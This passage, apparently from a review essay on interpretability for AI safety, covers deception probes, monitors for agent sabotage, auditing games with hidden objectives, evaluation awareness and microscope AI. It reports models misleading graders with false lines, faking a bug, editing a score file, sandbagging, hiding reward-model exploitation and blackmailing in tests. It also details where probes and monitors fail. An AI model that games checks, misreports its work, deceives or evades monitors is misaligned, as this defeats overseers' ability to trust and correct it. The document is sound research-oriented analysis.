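Natarajan and colleagues tested the standard Apollo recipe on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, using ten datasets of different kinds of deception. On one dataset, in which models were pressured to lie about facts they knew, the probe's AUROC was 0.374, which is worse than guessing, because it tended to score honest answers higher than lies. A probe trained with instructions about lying under pressure reached 0.697 on the same dataset. Averaged over all ten datasets, the standard probe reached 0.689 and the best single probe 0.721. Choosing the most suitable probe for each dataset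 raised the average to 0.797, but the researchers chose after seeing the results, so a developer should expect a lower average.

They also trained probes on examples from the same dataset as the test, and these reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contained the relevant information, but it was hard to find without examples of that particular kind of lie.

Probes have had especially great difficulty detecting sandbagging. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), a probe trained on role-play reached an AUROC of only 0.606 on sandbagging, and selecting the most relevant parts of the activations raised it to 0.662. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), probes gave clearly raised scores for one sandbagging model, Cedar, but not for another, Oak. Unrelated quirks in some models also caused false positives.

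In a broader test, Cooney and colleagues first instructed 31 open models to lie about trivia questions the models could answer correctly. All their detectors worked better on more capable models, which is encouraging for the use of probes on future systems. But the detectors did much worse on models trained to lie.

They built 13 of these model organisms. Some had learned to treat every user as female. These models used feminine forms when they translated a user's sentence into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, and 0.5 is chance. An Apollo-style probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on instructed lies to 0.52 on the model organisms. A new probe that read the activations after asking the model "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

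The two probes seem to have failed for different reasons. The Apollo-style probe also performed at chance when the researchers merely instructed an ordinary model to conceal the user's gender, so this type of lie was probably too unlike the probe's training examples. The "did you lie?" probe did well in that test, which suggests that training a model to lie changed the signal this probe relied on.

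A language model that read the written reasoning scored highest, at 0.82. But the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning, so the comparison favoured this method. They concluded that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, but could still provide clues in an audit.

If a developer catches a model deceiving in real use, a few confirmed cases might be enough to build a better probe. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) found that with only one to ten positive examples, probes generally worked better when trained with many negative examples than with an equal number. The tests involved spam and honesty, so the result may not hold for strategic deception. Someone also has to catch the first cases by another method.

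### Probes against monitors that read the transcript

*Telling FIBS* provides much stronger evidence for probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation FAR.AI, assembled 163,016 conversations, half of which contained knowing falsehoods. They trained several kinds of probe on these conversations, from simple linear probes to small networks that combined activations from several layers and many tokens.

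They tested these probes on AI agents doing multi-step computer tasks. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to pay friends back after a holiday. In some runs, the agent also received a hidden instruction to do something harmful, such as sending money to another account. After each step, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They inserted the answer "No" and recorded the probe's score, then did the same with "Yes". They used the difference between the two scores to judge whether the step looked suspicious.

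The comparison was with black-box monitors, language models that read the transcript and rated how suspicious each step was. On Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, the best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7% in a set of scenarios called SHADE-Arena, against 97.7% for the strongest monitor. In BashArena, a set of 628 computer administration tasks, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%. The detectors differed much more at low false-alarm rates. The table shows the share of BashArena steps, from the start of the sabotage onward, that each detector caught when it wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless steps.

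| Agent | Probe | Claude Haiku 5.5 as monitor | Agent's own model as monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73% | 35% | 42% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 66% | 51% | No usable threshold |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 48% | 76% |

The probes did not perform best in every test. When Kimi K3 was the agent in SHADE-Arena, GPT-6.1 Sol caught 65.1% of the steps and the best probe caught 64.5%. Commercial monitors were at a disadvantage because they or their providers refused to process some steps. The researchers treated refusals as maximum suspicion, which helped the monitors catch sabotage but also caused false alarms.

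A more important limitation is that none of the monitors saw the agent's written reasoning. Hollinsworth and colleagues sensibly left it out because they wanted to prepare for models whose reasoning people cannot read or trust, so they did not show that probes beat the best monitoring available today. They also set each detector's threshold on the same data they used to test it. In normal use, a developer has to set the threshold beforehand, and Gao's results suggest that a threshold set this way can work very badly.

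Even a 1% false-alarm rate per step could be too high for long tasks. The BashArena runs of Qwen3.5-397B averaged about 66 steps. If false alarms occurred independently, almost half of the honest runs of that length would trigger at least one. The researchers say false positives may be a challenge in realistic use.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained one model to steer certain customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and to deny having this goal. A second model gave the same denial truthfully. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts could not show which model was lying, but a probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 99.5%.

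Advocates of interpretability have long said it would be needed in cases like this. But the researchers also tried a simpler method on the Bird Labs model and seven models from Cooney and colleagues. They asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". The simpler method had a median AUROC of 91.3%, against 90.8% for the probe. The experiment therefore provides little reason to read the activations where the simpler method is available.

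The Bird Labs model also exposed a potentially serious weakness in the probe. The model had learned to promote the company only to enterprise customers. When the researchers told it that the user was on the free tier, it still denied having this goal. The probe flagged only 2% of those denials, no more than it flagged honest ones. The researchers suggest that the model then behaves like a different character that does not "believe" it has the goal. A developer who questioned the model only as a free user could conclude that nothing was wrong.

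### Detecting cheating

Misbehaviour is easier to detect with probes when it is common, as reward hacking can be. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task without doing what the developer wanted, for example by copying a memorised solution when told to solve the problem. It does not always involve a lie, but the model may represent internally that it is cheating.

Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) examined three capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three agent benchmarks. Between 50% and 96% of the runs contained reward hacking. The researchers found a direction associated with it by comparing average activations on simple, artificial coding examples. To check what the direction represented, they looked for internet texts that activated it strongly. One described manufacturers designing computers to do well on a speed test without being fast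 in normal use. Another described an AI system that hid information in an image to cheat at its task. Neither text resembled the coding examples, which is good evidence that the direction represents cheating in general.

Goodfire reports that its probes caught cases that monitors missed when reading the model's written reasoning. The company sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in this result. Still, the base rate of cheating favors this use of probes. If half of all runs involve cheating, a probe with 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate is right in about 99% of its alarms, compared with 0.1% in the earlier example. Developers could therefore use such probes to find badly designed training tasks long before they could rely on probes to catch rare sabotage.

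### Who decides which examples are lies?

All these error rates depend on correct labels, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers do not yet have enough examples they can confidently label as strategic deception or honesty. A model told to act as a dishonest trader may be deceiving someone or only playing the role. A prompt can also change what the model appears to believe, in which case its false answer is sincere.

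Smith and colleagues give the example of a model that summarised loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned this, or it may have acquired a habit of writing harsher summaries for some people. To find out which, Smith and colleagues recommend changing the situation and watching how the model responds.

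Cooney and colleagues point out a circularity in the search for better labels. To prove that a model is lying, researchers have to find out what it really believes, which already requires a kind of lie detector. They can therefore test new detectors only on lies that some other method can reveal, which excludes the lies that are hardest to detect. Labeling mistakes add to the problem. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check one published dataset, its labels differed for 34% of the answers marked as lies.

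A failed detection is hard to interpret for the same reason. In the FIBS experiments, the probe had an AUROC of only 63% on a model trained to give wrong answers to maths questions. This rose to 93% when the conversation already contained an example of the hidden behaviour. The researchers argue that without such an example, the model may not have believed it had the goal. They present other evidence for this and may be right, but researchers could use the same explanation to excuse almost any missed detection.

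Uncertain labels matter less for a monitor meant to stop harmful actions. Sending a user's money to the wrong account is harmful whether the agent is scheming or acting on reflex, and people can check where the money went. Uncertain labels matter much more if a developer wants to use a probe's negative result as evidence that a model has no hidden goals.

### Could a model hide deception completely?

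Another argument is that no detector could ever be reliable. Results in cryptography imply that a program can contain behaviour that nobody could find with any realistic amount of computation, even with its full code. A large neural network is flexible enough to implement such a program, so a model could in principle conceal deception from every interpretability tool.

The interpretability researcher Dmitry Vaintrob accepts most of this in *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a reply to Segerie's critique. He agrees that a network's parameters have room for deception that no general method could distinguish from harmless randomness. But he argues that training finds algorithms a network can learn in small steps, and he expects these to be far more orderly than a program designed to hide a secret. He compares this to ordinary software, where engineers prove important properties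 of many programs that people use, even though no method can prove what every possible program will do.

Vaintrob also doubts that a detector would have to explain every neuron. Engineers can work out whether a bridge is stable without tracking each crystal in the steel, because small-scale details affect the bridge only through a few large-scale properties. If neural networks are similar, deception would be a large-scale behaviour, and a monitor might need to check only a handful of such behaviours for each token.

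Vaintrob calls this a plausible story and does not claim it is more likely than not. It answers the claim that detection must fail, because the cryptographic argument shows only that undetectable deception can exist, not that ordinary training would produce it. But it is not evidence that today's probes would work on a strategic deceiver, and he thinks very powerful AI will probably arrive before researchers have even rough methods for tracking deception. His reply is also weaker if someone deliberately builds a model to hide a behaviour, or if developers train a model against a detector and so reward whatever the detector misses.

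## Can an audit before release find goals that nobody knew to look for?

Auditors often do not know what, if anything, is wrong with a model, so they may have no labelled examples to train a probe on. They have to think of the right problem before they can test for it, and several of the tools Anthropic published in 2026 are meant to help them think of it.

### From an odd answer to its cause

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic found the cause.

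At first the auditors had only vague guesses. Using a tool that turns activations into text, they read the model's activations throughout a conversation that ended in Russian. The readings referred to Russian long before the model wrote any, and even before the user mentioned vodka, the first obvious cue. The auditors then hypothesized that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker.

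To test this, they replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian, as the early readings would suggest. They also examined five conversations that each switched to a different language. The eventual language appeared in the readings well before the switch, and other foreign languages hardly ever did. The auditors suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, which would teach a model to guess what language a user "really" spoke. They later found training data that matched this description.

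The auditors got the idea from the readings and most of their evidence for it from the edited prompt and the training data. Auditors can also test an idea by steering, as in the swap from Texas to California. But this audit started from visibly strange behavior, and a model that conceals a goal may never show any.

### The 2025 auditing game

Nobody can measure how often audits succeed on models whose flaws are unknown. So in 2025 Anthropic researchers built a model with a concealed objective and challenged auditors to find it.

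The target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that tried to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly. A reward model is a second model that scores answers during training, in place of human judgement. If it makes a systematic error, such as giving higher scores to answers that contain a certain phrase, the model being trained can learn to exploit the error instead of giving better answers.

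The researchers trained the target model in two stages. First, they added invented documents to its pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text. The documents described a fictional University of Oxford study of 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly shared. These ranged from harmless ones, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, to harmful ones, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. Then the researchers trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

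An auditor could discover some of the odd behaviors just by asking the model for recipes, but to win, the auditor had to find the single goal behind all of them.

Some interpretability tools did help auditors win, but according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), they did so by helping the auditor trace the odd behaviour back to the training data that had caused it. In a later version of the game, AI agents served as auditors. Agents with a sparse autoencoder could win if it had been trained on the same data as the target, including the fake study, but failed if it had been trained on text without the study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the autoencoder may have been little more than a complicated way to search for incriminating documents.

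Developers have their own training data, so searching it is a good way to audit a model. But the search may miss the goals that worry safety researchers most, because the documents responsible could be extremely rare, or a goal could emerge from training without any one document causing it. An outside auditor may also have no access to the data.

### Putting activations into words

The tool from the Russian case is a natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic published in May 2026. Slava Chalnev independently developed a very similar method. The autoencoder has two modules, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser takes the activations at a single token in one layer and writes a description of them. The reconstructor receives only this description and tries to rebuild the original activations. If it succeeds, the description must have carried much of the information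 in the activations.

Call the original activations *h* and the rebuilt ones *ĥ*. The reconstruction error is

‖h − ĥ‖²

which means the differences between matching numbers, squared and added up. Training adjusts both modules to reduce the average error. The reconstructor learns by ordinary fitting, with the descriptions as inputs and the true activations as the correct answers. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement: it writes descriptions, and training makes it more likely to write the kind that led to a good reconstruction.

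The researchers score the reconstruction by comparing its average error with the error from always guessing the average activations. If guessing gives an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder gives 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. The autoencoders in the study scored 0.6 to 0.8, so their descriptions left out a fair amount.

This training does not reward descriptions for being true, or even readable. The two modules could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both modules on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. They later tested for a private code by paraphrasing the finished descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The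 reconstructions became only slightly worse, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the words carried most of the information.

The researchers also used steering to test whether the descriptions captured anything the model relied on. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". The description of its activations at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. When the edit was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the verses were odd, so the description captured the plan imperfectly.

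### The game without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then returned to the auditing game, again with an AI agent as the auditor. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it did not know about the 2025 game. The agent could always talk to the target, and in some runs it could also use a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or a search of the training data. This time the researchers trained both autoencoders only on generic text, without the fake study.

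| Data the agent could search | Effect of the sparse autoencoder | Effect of the natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | No reliable improvement | Found the motive in 12–15% of runs, against less than 3% without it |
| Pretraining text only, including the fake study | No reliable improvement | No improvement, because searching the text already worked well |
| All training data | No reliable improvement | More successful runs |

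In a typical successful run, the agent asked the model for a recipe, noticed chocolate in it and read the activations across the answer. Some of the descriptions labelled the chocolate as a known bias of reward models. The sparse autoencoder had features for individual habits, including chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

A success rate of 12–15% is low, but a developer can run an AI auditor many times. At these rates, ten separate runs would have a 72–80% chance of including at least one success, compared with at most about 26% without the tool. The developer would still have to recognise the correct report among eight or nine wrong ones. In the experiment, a grader that knew the answer identified the correct reports.

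The researchers also chose where to look based on earlier work, which had located a feature for reward-model bias in a layer just before the middle of the network. They placed the autoencoder in that layer. When they placed it two-thirds of the way through the network, the descriptions mentioned some of the target's specific biases but not the idea of reward models. They used that later position for the autoencoder they evaluated on Opus 4.6, so an auditor who knew nothing about the target might well have chosen it too and missed the motive.

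The descriptions did not help the agent find significantly more odd habits either. They mainly helped it connect a habit it had already noticed with the motive behind it.

Agents that could search only the pretraining text did better than agents that could search all the data. The agents with full access assumed that the problem came from the later stages of training and mostly searched there. More access can therefore make an audit worse if it encourages the auditor to follow a wrong hunch.

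The game's results also show that access to a model's internals does not guarantee progress. The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help in any of the three settings. Probes were also unreliable in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*.

### What the readings showed in real models

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's activations in words, when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before their release. In one training task, Mythos Preview had to write a script without using macros, which are shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code. It used a macro anyway and added a line to the script saying it had used none. Its written output did not explain why. The descriptions of its activations presented the false line as a way to mislead a grader.

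Anyone who checked the script could have seen that the line was false. The readings helped in judging whether it came from carelessness or an attempt to fool a grader, and the developer would need to respond differently to each.

The researchers studied a simpler case of hidden reasoning about rewards in Opus 4.6. They asked it for an odd number, but the instructions at the start of the conversation contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of its activations and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. The model gave odd numbers more often, and steering in a random direction had less effect. This is good evidence that the description captured something that influenced the answer. But the behaviour depended on small details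 of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

In another test, Opus 4.6 used a tool rigged to return 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately. The readings suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and had relied on its own result. A separate circuit analysis supported the finding that it had calculated the answer beforehand. References to deception appeared in the readings only when the model wrote its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

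### Does the model know it is a test?

The audit of Opus 4.6 also looked for unverbalised evaluation awareness, a problem that researchers had already named but could not easily detect. In a version of the blackmail test, the model declined to blackmail an engineer. Its reasoning did not mention a test, but one description of its activations read, "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

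To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had an AI grader read the description of each token. If any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test, they counted the whole transcript as showing awareness. By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts showed awareness on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested.

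The figure was 16% on a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files. Anthropic reported that it was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, and less than 1% in real conversations on its chat service. Recognising a well-known benchmark is not in itself worrying, and some descriptions only named the benchmark.

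These percentages are not the chance that the model believed it was in a test, because one description out of 50 is enough to flag a transcript. A false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 per description would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts. The method flagged two of the 50 real coding sessions in a control set, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The measure is more convincing for comparing conditions. It rose when the researchers steered the model towards thinking it was in a test and fell when they steered it away. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, it fell or stayed the same, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

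The method can also miss awareness of being tested that the model states openly. On the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than a grader that read the model's written output. Fifty tokens are a small sample of a response several thousand tokens long, but even the descriptions of tokens right next to the model's remarks about a test often didn't mention a test.

Figures for Mythos Preview suggest the same weakness. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's published assessment of the model, gives turn-by-turn results from a behavioural audit. In 6.5% of turns, only the internal readings indicated that the model was aware of being tested. In 0.8%, only its written output did, and in 0.3% both did. Another 9.4% were unclear. So the internal readings clearly detected awareness in only about a quarter of the turns where the model wrote that it was being tested. If they are no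 better at detecting unspoken awareness, its true rate could be much higher than 6.5%.

A developer could also ask the model whether a conversation looked like a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue against relying on this, because the model might work out the answer only when asked, and a deceptive model might lie. The verbaliser receives only one token's activations, so it has less opportunity to make new inferences, though it could still make some.

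### Switching off the suspicion

Detecting a model's awareness of a test doesn't show how the model would behave without that awareness. Researchers tried to find out in the blackmail experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5, using the Jacobian lens (J-lens), which Anthropic published in July 2026.

The lens links activations to words the model is disposed to say, either immediately or later. A small change in the activations at one layer affects the final layer at the same token and at every later one. A table of these effects is called a Jacobian. The researchers calculated such tables for 1,000 prompts and averaged them to get a single table *J* for each layer. With *h* for the activations and *W* for the table the model normally uses to turn its final activations into word scores, the lens calculates, apart from a rescaling step,

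scores = W · J · h

The highest-scoring words roughly describe what the model represents internally. The averaging separates a general tendency to mention a concept from the particular word the model is about to write. The description is much cruder than a sentence from a natural language autoencoder, but the lens doesn't use a second language model that could make up details.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the lens, describes the experiment. As the model read about an executive's affair, the lens showed words such as "leverage". When the model read that the executive planned to shut it down, the lens showed "threat" and "survival". To stop the model from recognizing the test, the researchers selected a few dozen words such as "fake" and removed the matching directions from its activations at every token.

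The model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs with the edit, or about 7%, and in none of 180 without it. In the large majority of edited runs it still refused and argued that blackmail was wrong regardless of its situation, so awareness of the test was not the only reason for its good behaviour.

This awareness was mostly visible in the model's written reasoning, which described the scenario as a test in 71% of the unedited runs. The edit reduced this to 3%. Anyone who read the reasoning would already have had good reason to distrust the result. The lens was mainly useful for removing the suspicion and rerunning the test.

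Researchers can try something similar without using a model's internals. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a 2025 study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research edited the written reasoning of OpenAI models. Removing statements about being tested led the models to take more covert actions, and adding them led to fewer. The two methods agree, which makes both results more believable. But this method can't remove a suspicion of being tested that the model never writes down.

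The J-lens also provided clues about misconduct in the audit of Opus 4.6. In one case, the model failed to find a bug in an operating system's core code and decided to invent one. The word "panic" appeared in the readings when it changed course, and "fake" appeared before it had written any word related to deception. In another case, the model had to improve a system's performance score and edited the score file instead. The lens showed "realistic" as the model decided to make the edit and "manipulation" as it typed the false values. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) says that "realistic" probably reflected an intention to make the numbers look plausible.

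The original lens gives every token equal weight when averaging, although some contribute mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens, which groups similar activations, calculates a separate table for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, it showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

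### Explanations that are made up

A natural language autoencoder always produces a fluent description, even when the description is wrong. One description of the rabbit couplet included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. A description of a text about Korean historical records referred to a specific Korean chronicle that the text did not name.

An auditor can catch mistakes like these by checking the original text. An invented claim about a model's motives is much harder to catch, because there is nothing to check it against. Because the verbaliser is a capable language model, it could infer a plausible motive that the activations do not contain.

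Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied the mistakes they could check to learn which claims deserve more trust. Claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. In principle, the reconstructor could help too, since deleting a false claim should do little damage to the reconstruction. Deleting true claims did more damage on average, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. All these tests concerned claims about the text the model was reading, so the same rules may not work for claims about the model's intentions.

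An auditor can misinterpret even an accurate reading. In what seems to be the same kind of test as the rigged sum, the J-lens showed the word "hiding" as Opus 4.6 called the tool, before any wrong answer had come back. The researchers attribute the word to the instructions, which described tool calls as private, but an auditor could easily take it as a sign of a plan to deceive.

The amount of computation required also limits the method. A natural language autoencoder generates about 500 tokens for every activation it describes. Describing the activation at every token of a 100,000-token transcript would produce 50 million tokens, so auditors have to choose which passages to examine this way, which is a serious handicap when they don't know what they are looking for.

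### Comparing neurons before and after training

The November 2026 work by Shone and Dunlap uses a different kind of clue, the changes a model undergoes in its final stages of training. Developers usually have a copy of the model from before those stages. If the stages introduced a hidden behaviour, an auditor can compare each neuron in the two versions and look for the changes responsible.

Shone and Dunlap tried this on three kinds of model organism. Some had a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, some had become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow task, and some had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. They report that neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. But the method depends on having a clean earlier version of the model, and a problem already present before the final training would not stand out.

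Shone and Dunlap studied "unlearned" knowledge about cyberattacks in 23 public models. For 1,987 multiple-choice questions, they compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text of the possible answers, instead of scoring the questions in the usual way. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports that in 14 of the 23, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions the original model had got right.

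That count came from the models' output probabilities, so a better behavioural test was enough to produce it. Examining the models' neurons helped explain it. In the models that seemed to have forgotten most successfully, certain neurons had become 20 to 100 times more active on cybersecurity text. They added noise that disrupted the answer but left the knowledge in place. In some models, restoring a small group of altered neurons brought back the lost answers, while restoring random neurons had almost no effect. The study did not test whether the models could help anyone carry out an attack.

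### Are planted flaws easier to find?

Success on a model organism may be only weak evidence that an audit would find goals that arise by accident. The target in the auditing game had been trained on documents that described its flaw in plain English, so it already had a concept that a verbaliser could name. A goal that developed gradually during ordinary training might be a loose collection of tendencies with no name. The game's success rates also come from a single target, so they can't show how much the results would vary between flaws.

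In one experiment, Anthropic researchers showed Claude a Spanish passage and used the J-lens to swap the internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude said French when asked which language the passage was in, but continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to do so. It evidently used information about the language that the edit had not touched. According to the paper that introduced the lens, a well-practised form of misbehaviour might likewise bypass the patterns the lens can read. A habit that training has rewarded thousands of times could be practised enough to do this.

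Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a model might be unable to describe its own backdoor trigger even when other interpretability methods can detect it. Different tools probably miss different things, which is a good reason to use several.

The findings on production models are the best evidence against the objection. Nobody deliberately trained Opus 4.6 to answer in Russian or Mythos Preview to plant a false line for a grader. The unlearning methods are another example, since their developers meant to remove knowledge, not hide it. Interpretability helped explain all these problems, so it is useful for more than flaws that researchers introduced on purpose.

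However, most of these investigations began with visible behavior, such as the model writing in the wrong language, ignoring a tool, editing a score file or using a forbidden macro. Evaluation awareness could be invisible in the output, but the researchers already knew to look for it and built a grader to detect it. No published case clearly shows auditors finding an unsuspected goal by reading the internals of a model that seemed normal. The closest case is a model organism that had learned in training to write subtly sabotaged code. On ordinary coding requests, the J-lens showed words such as "secretly" and "fraud" even when the model's output looked unremarkable, and it showed no such words for an unmodified model.

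Real misconduct could test audits more fairly than planted flaws do. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people and systems with cyber exploits and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Anthropic's interpretability team now helps investigate such incidents. These investigations are easier than an audit because they start from a known act. But a developer could give the same model to auditors who have not heard about the incident, let only some of them use its internals, and see who finds the tendency first.

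## Could people use a model's knowledge without running it as an agent?

Probes and audits are meant to show whether a model is safe to use. Microscope AI would avoid part of the problem of establishing this, because people would act on the model's knowledge themselves and never run the model as an agent.

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* illustrates the idea with Google Translate, which gives its users translations. A microscope version would instead show them the network's knowledge of languages, so they could translate better on their own.

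### What the proposal assumes

Hubinger developed the idea in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a model to predict data, such as medical records. During training, they would use interpretability tools to check that the model was only predicting and not optimising (searching for ways to achieve a goal). Then they would study its internals to extract what it had learned about the data, and people would use that knowledge to make decisions. Researchers would still have to run the model to record its activations, but it would not choose any actions.

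This approach would make AI safer only if the model is safe while people train and study it, people can understand what it knows, and people with that knowledge can compete with people who use agents.

Hubinger himself had doubts about the first assumption. It may be impossible to separate predicting from optimising, because a model that can predict the best action for a company probably has to search for that action. Even if they can be separated, the tools have to detect optimisation before the model learns to deceive them. He also cited the safety researcher Paul Christiano's argument that a perfect predictor might contain deceptive optimisation. That argument concerns an ideal that no real computer can reach, so it may not apply to real models.

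Microscope AI still needs very reliable interpretability, because the check for optimisation has to show that the model isn't doing any. A failed check is less dangerous than it would be with an agent, though, because a model that takes no actions has fewer ways to cause harm.

No published experiment has tested this assumption on a model that anyone considered dangerous. The experiments on extracting knowledge used models that play chess or analyse biological data, and mainly tested whether people can understand what a model has learned.

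### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas in its network that human players lacked. They then tried to teach these ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

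AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. The researchers compared its activations along the continuation it preferred with its activations along a worse one. They looked for a direction *v* that scored the preferred continuation at least as high at every step *t*:

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

Here *z⁺* stands for the activations along the preferred continuation and *z⁻* for those along the worse one. Many directions can satisfy these conditions, so the researchers chose the one whose entries had the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to involve few neurons. They hoped it would represent the idea behind AlphaZero's plan.

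They then discarded most of the candidates. To test whether each idea could be taught, they collected positions that illustrated it and used an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero as a student. The student had to disagree with the final version about the best move in most of these positions, then improve on new positions after training on a few examples. Requiring that the student not already know the idea removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers dropped 27.1% of the remainder because AlphaZero's games did not consistently account for them better than human games did. At those rates, fewer than 20 out of 1,000 candidates would remain.

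Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the surviving concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. In total, they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the continuations and 24 of 51 afterward. All four improved, though one only went from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

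In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked a pawn move that weakened the opposing king, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The weakness made a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmasters described some of the ideas as new or unnatural, which is some evidence that people did not already know them.

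The study is only a proof of concept. The researchers acknowledge that the grandmasters might have learned to look for stranger moves in general. They compared training the AI student on the concept puzzles with training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they made no such comparison for the grandmasters. The study also counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. That is reasonable in chess, where AlphaZero has proved its strength by winning, but few other fields have such a clear test of whether a model is right.

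The researchers also never managed to put the concepts fully into words. They concede that it may not be clear what the puzzles for a concept have in common. The grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's moves, and the researchers used their analysis of its internals to choose which moves to show them. This is a weaker kind of extraction than Hubinger described, though it may be the only kind available for some knowledge.

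The best-known example of learning from a model's internals used AlphaZero, which would also fail Hubinger's safety check because it was built to search for winning moves. Microscope AI is meant to avoid models of this kind.

### A possible sign of Alzheimer's disease

In one medical case, researchers could state what they had learned. Prima Mente's model Pleiades can detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood, and Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes an attempt to find out how it does so.

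The researchers expected the model to rely on methylation, a chemical marking of DNA that earlier studies had linked to the disease. Probes showed that its activations contained information about both methylation and the length of the DNA fragments. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder to identify nine features that accounted for most of the model's success at detecting the disease, and all nine were closely related to fragment length.

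To test this, they built a much simpler classifier that used 11 measurements of fragment length alone and did not need Pleiades. They developed it on data from 81 people and tested it on 25 people from a separate study, where it reached an AUROC of 0.78. A similar classifier based on methylation reached 0.55, close to guessing. Combining fragment length with methylation and estimates of which cells the DNA came from raised the AUROC to 0.84.

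The test included only 25 people, so these figures are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.56 to 0.95 for fragment length and from 0.29 to 0.79 for methylation, so the apparent advantage could be partly luck. Fragment length might also reflect how the samples were collected, and Goodfire acknowledges that only further experiments can establish a biological cause. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data for many uses). The result is promising, but calling it "major" seems premature until larger studies confirm it.

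### Mixed results in biology

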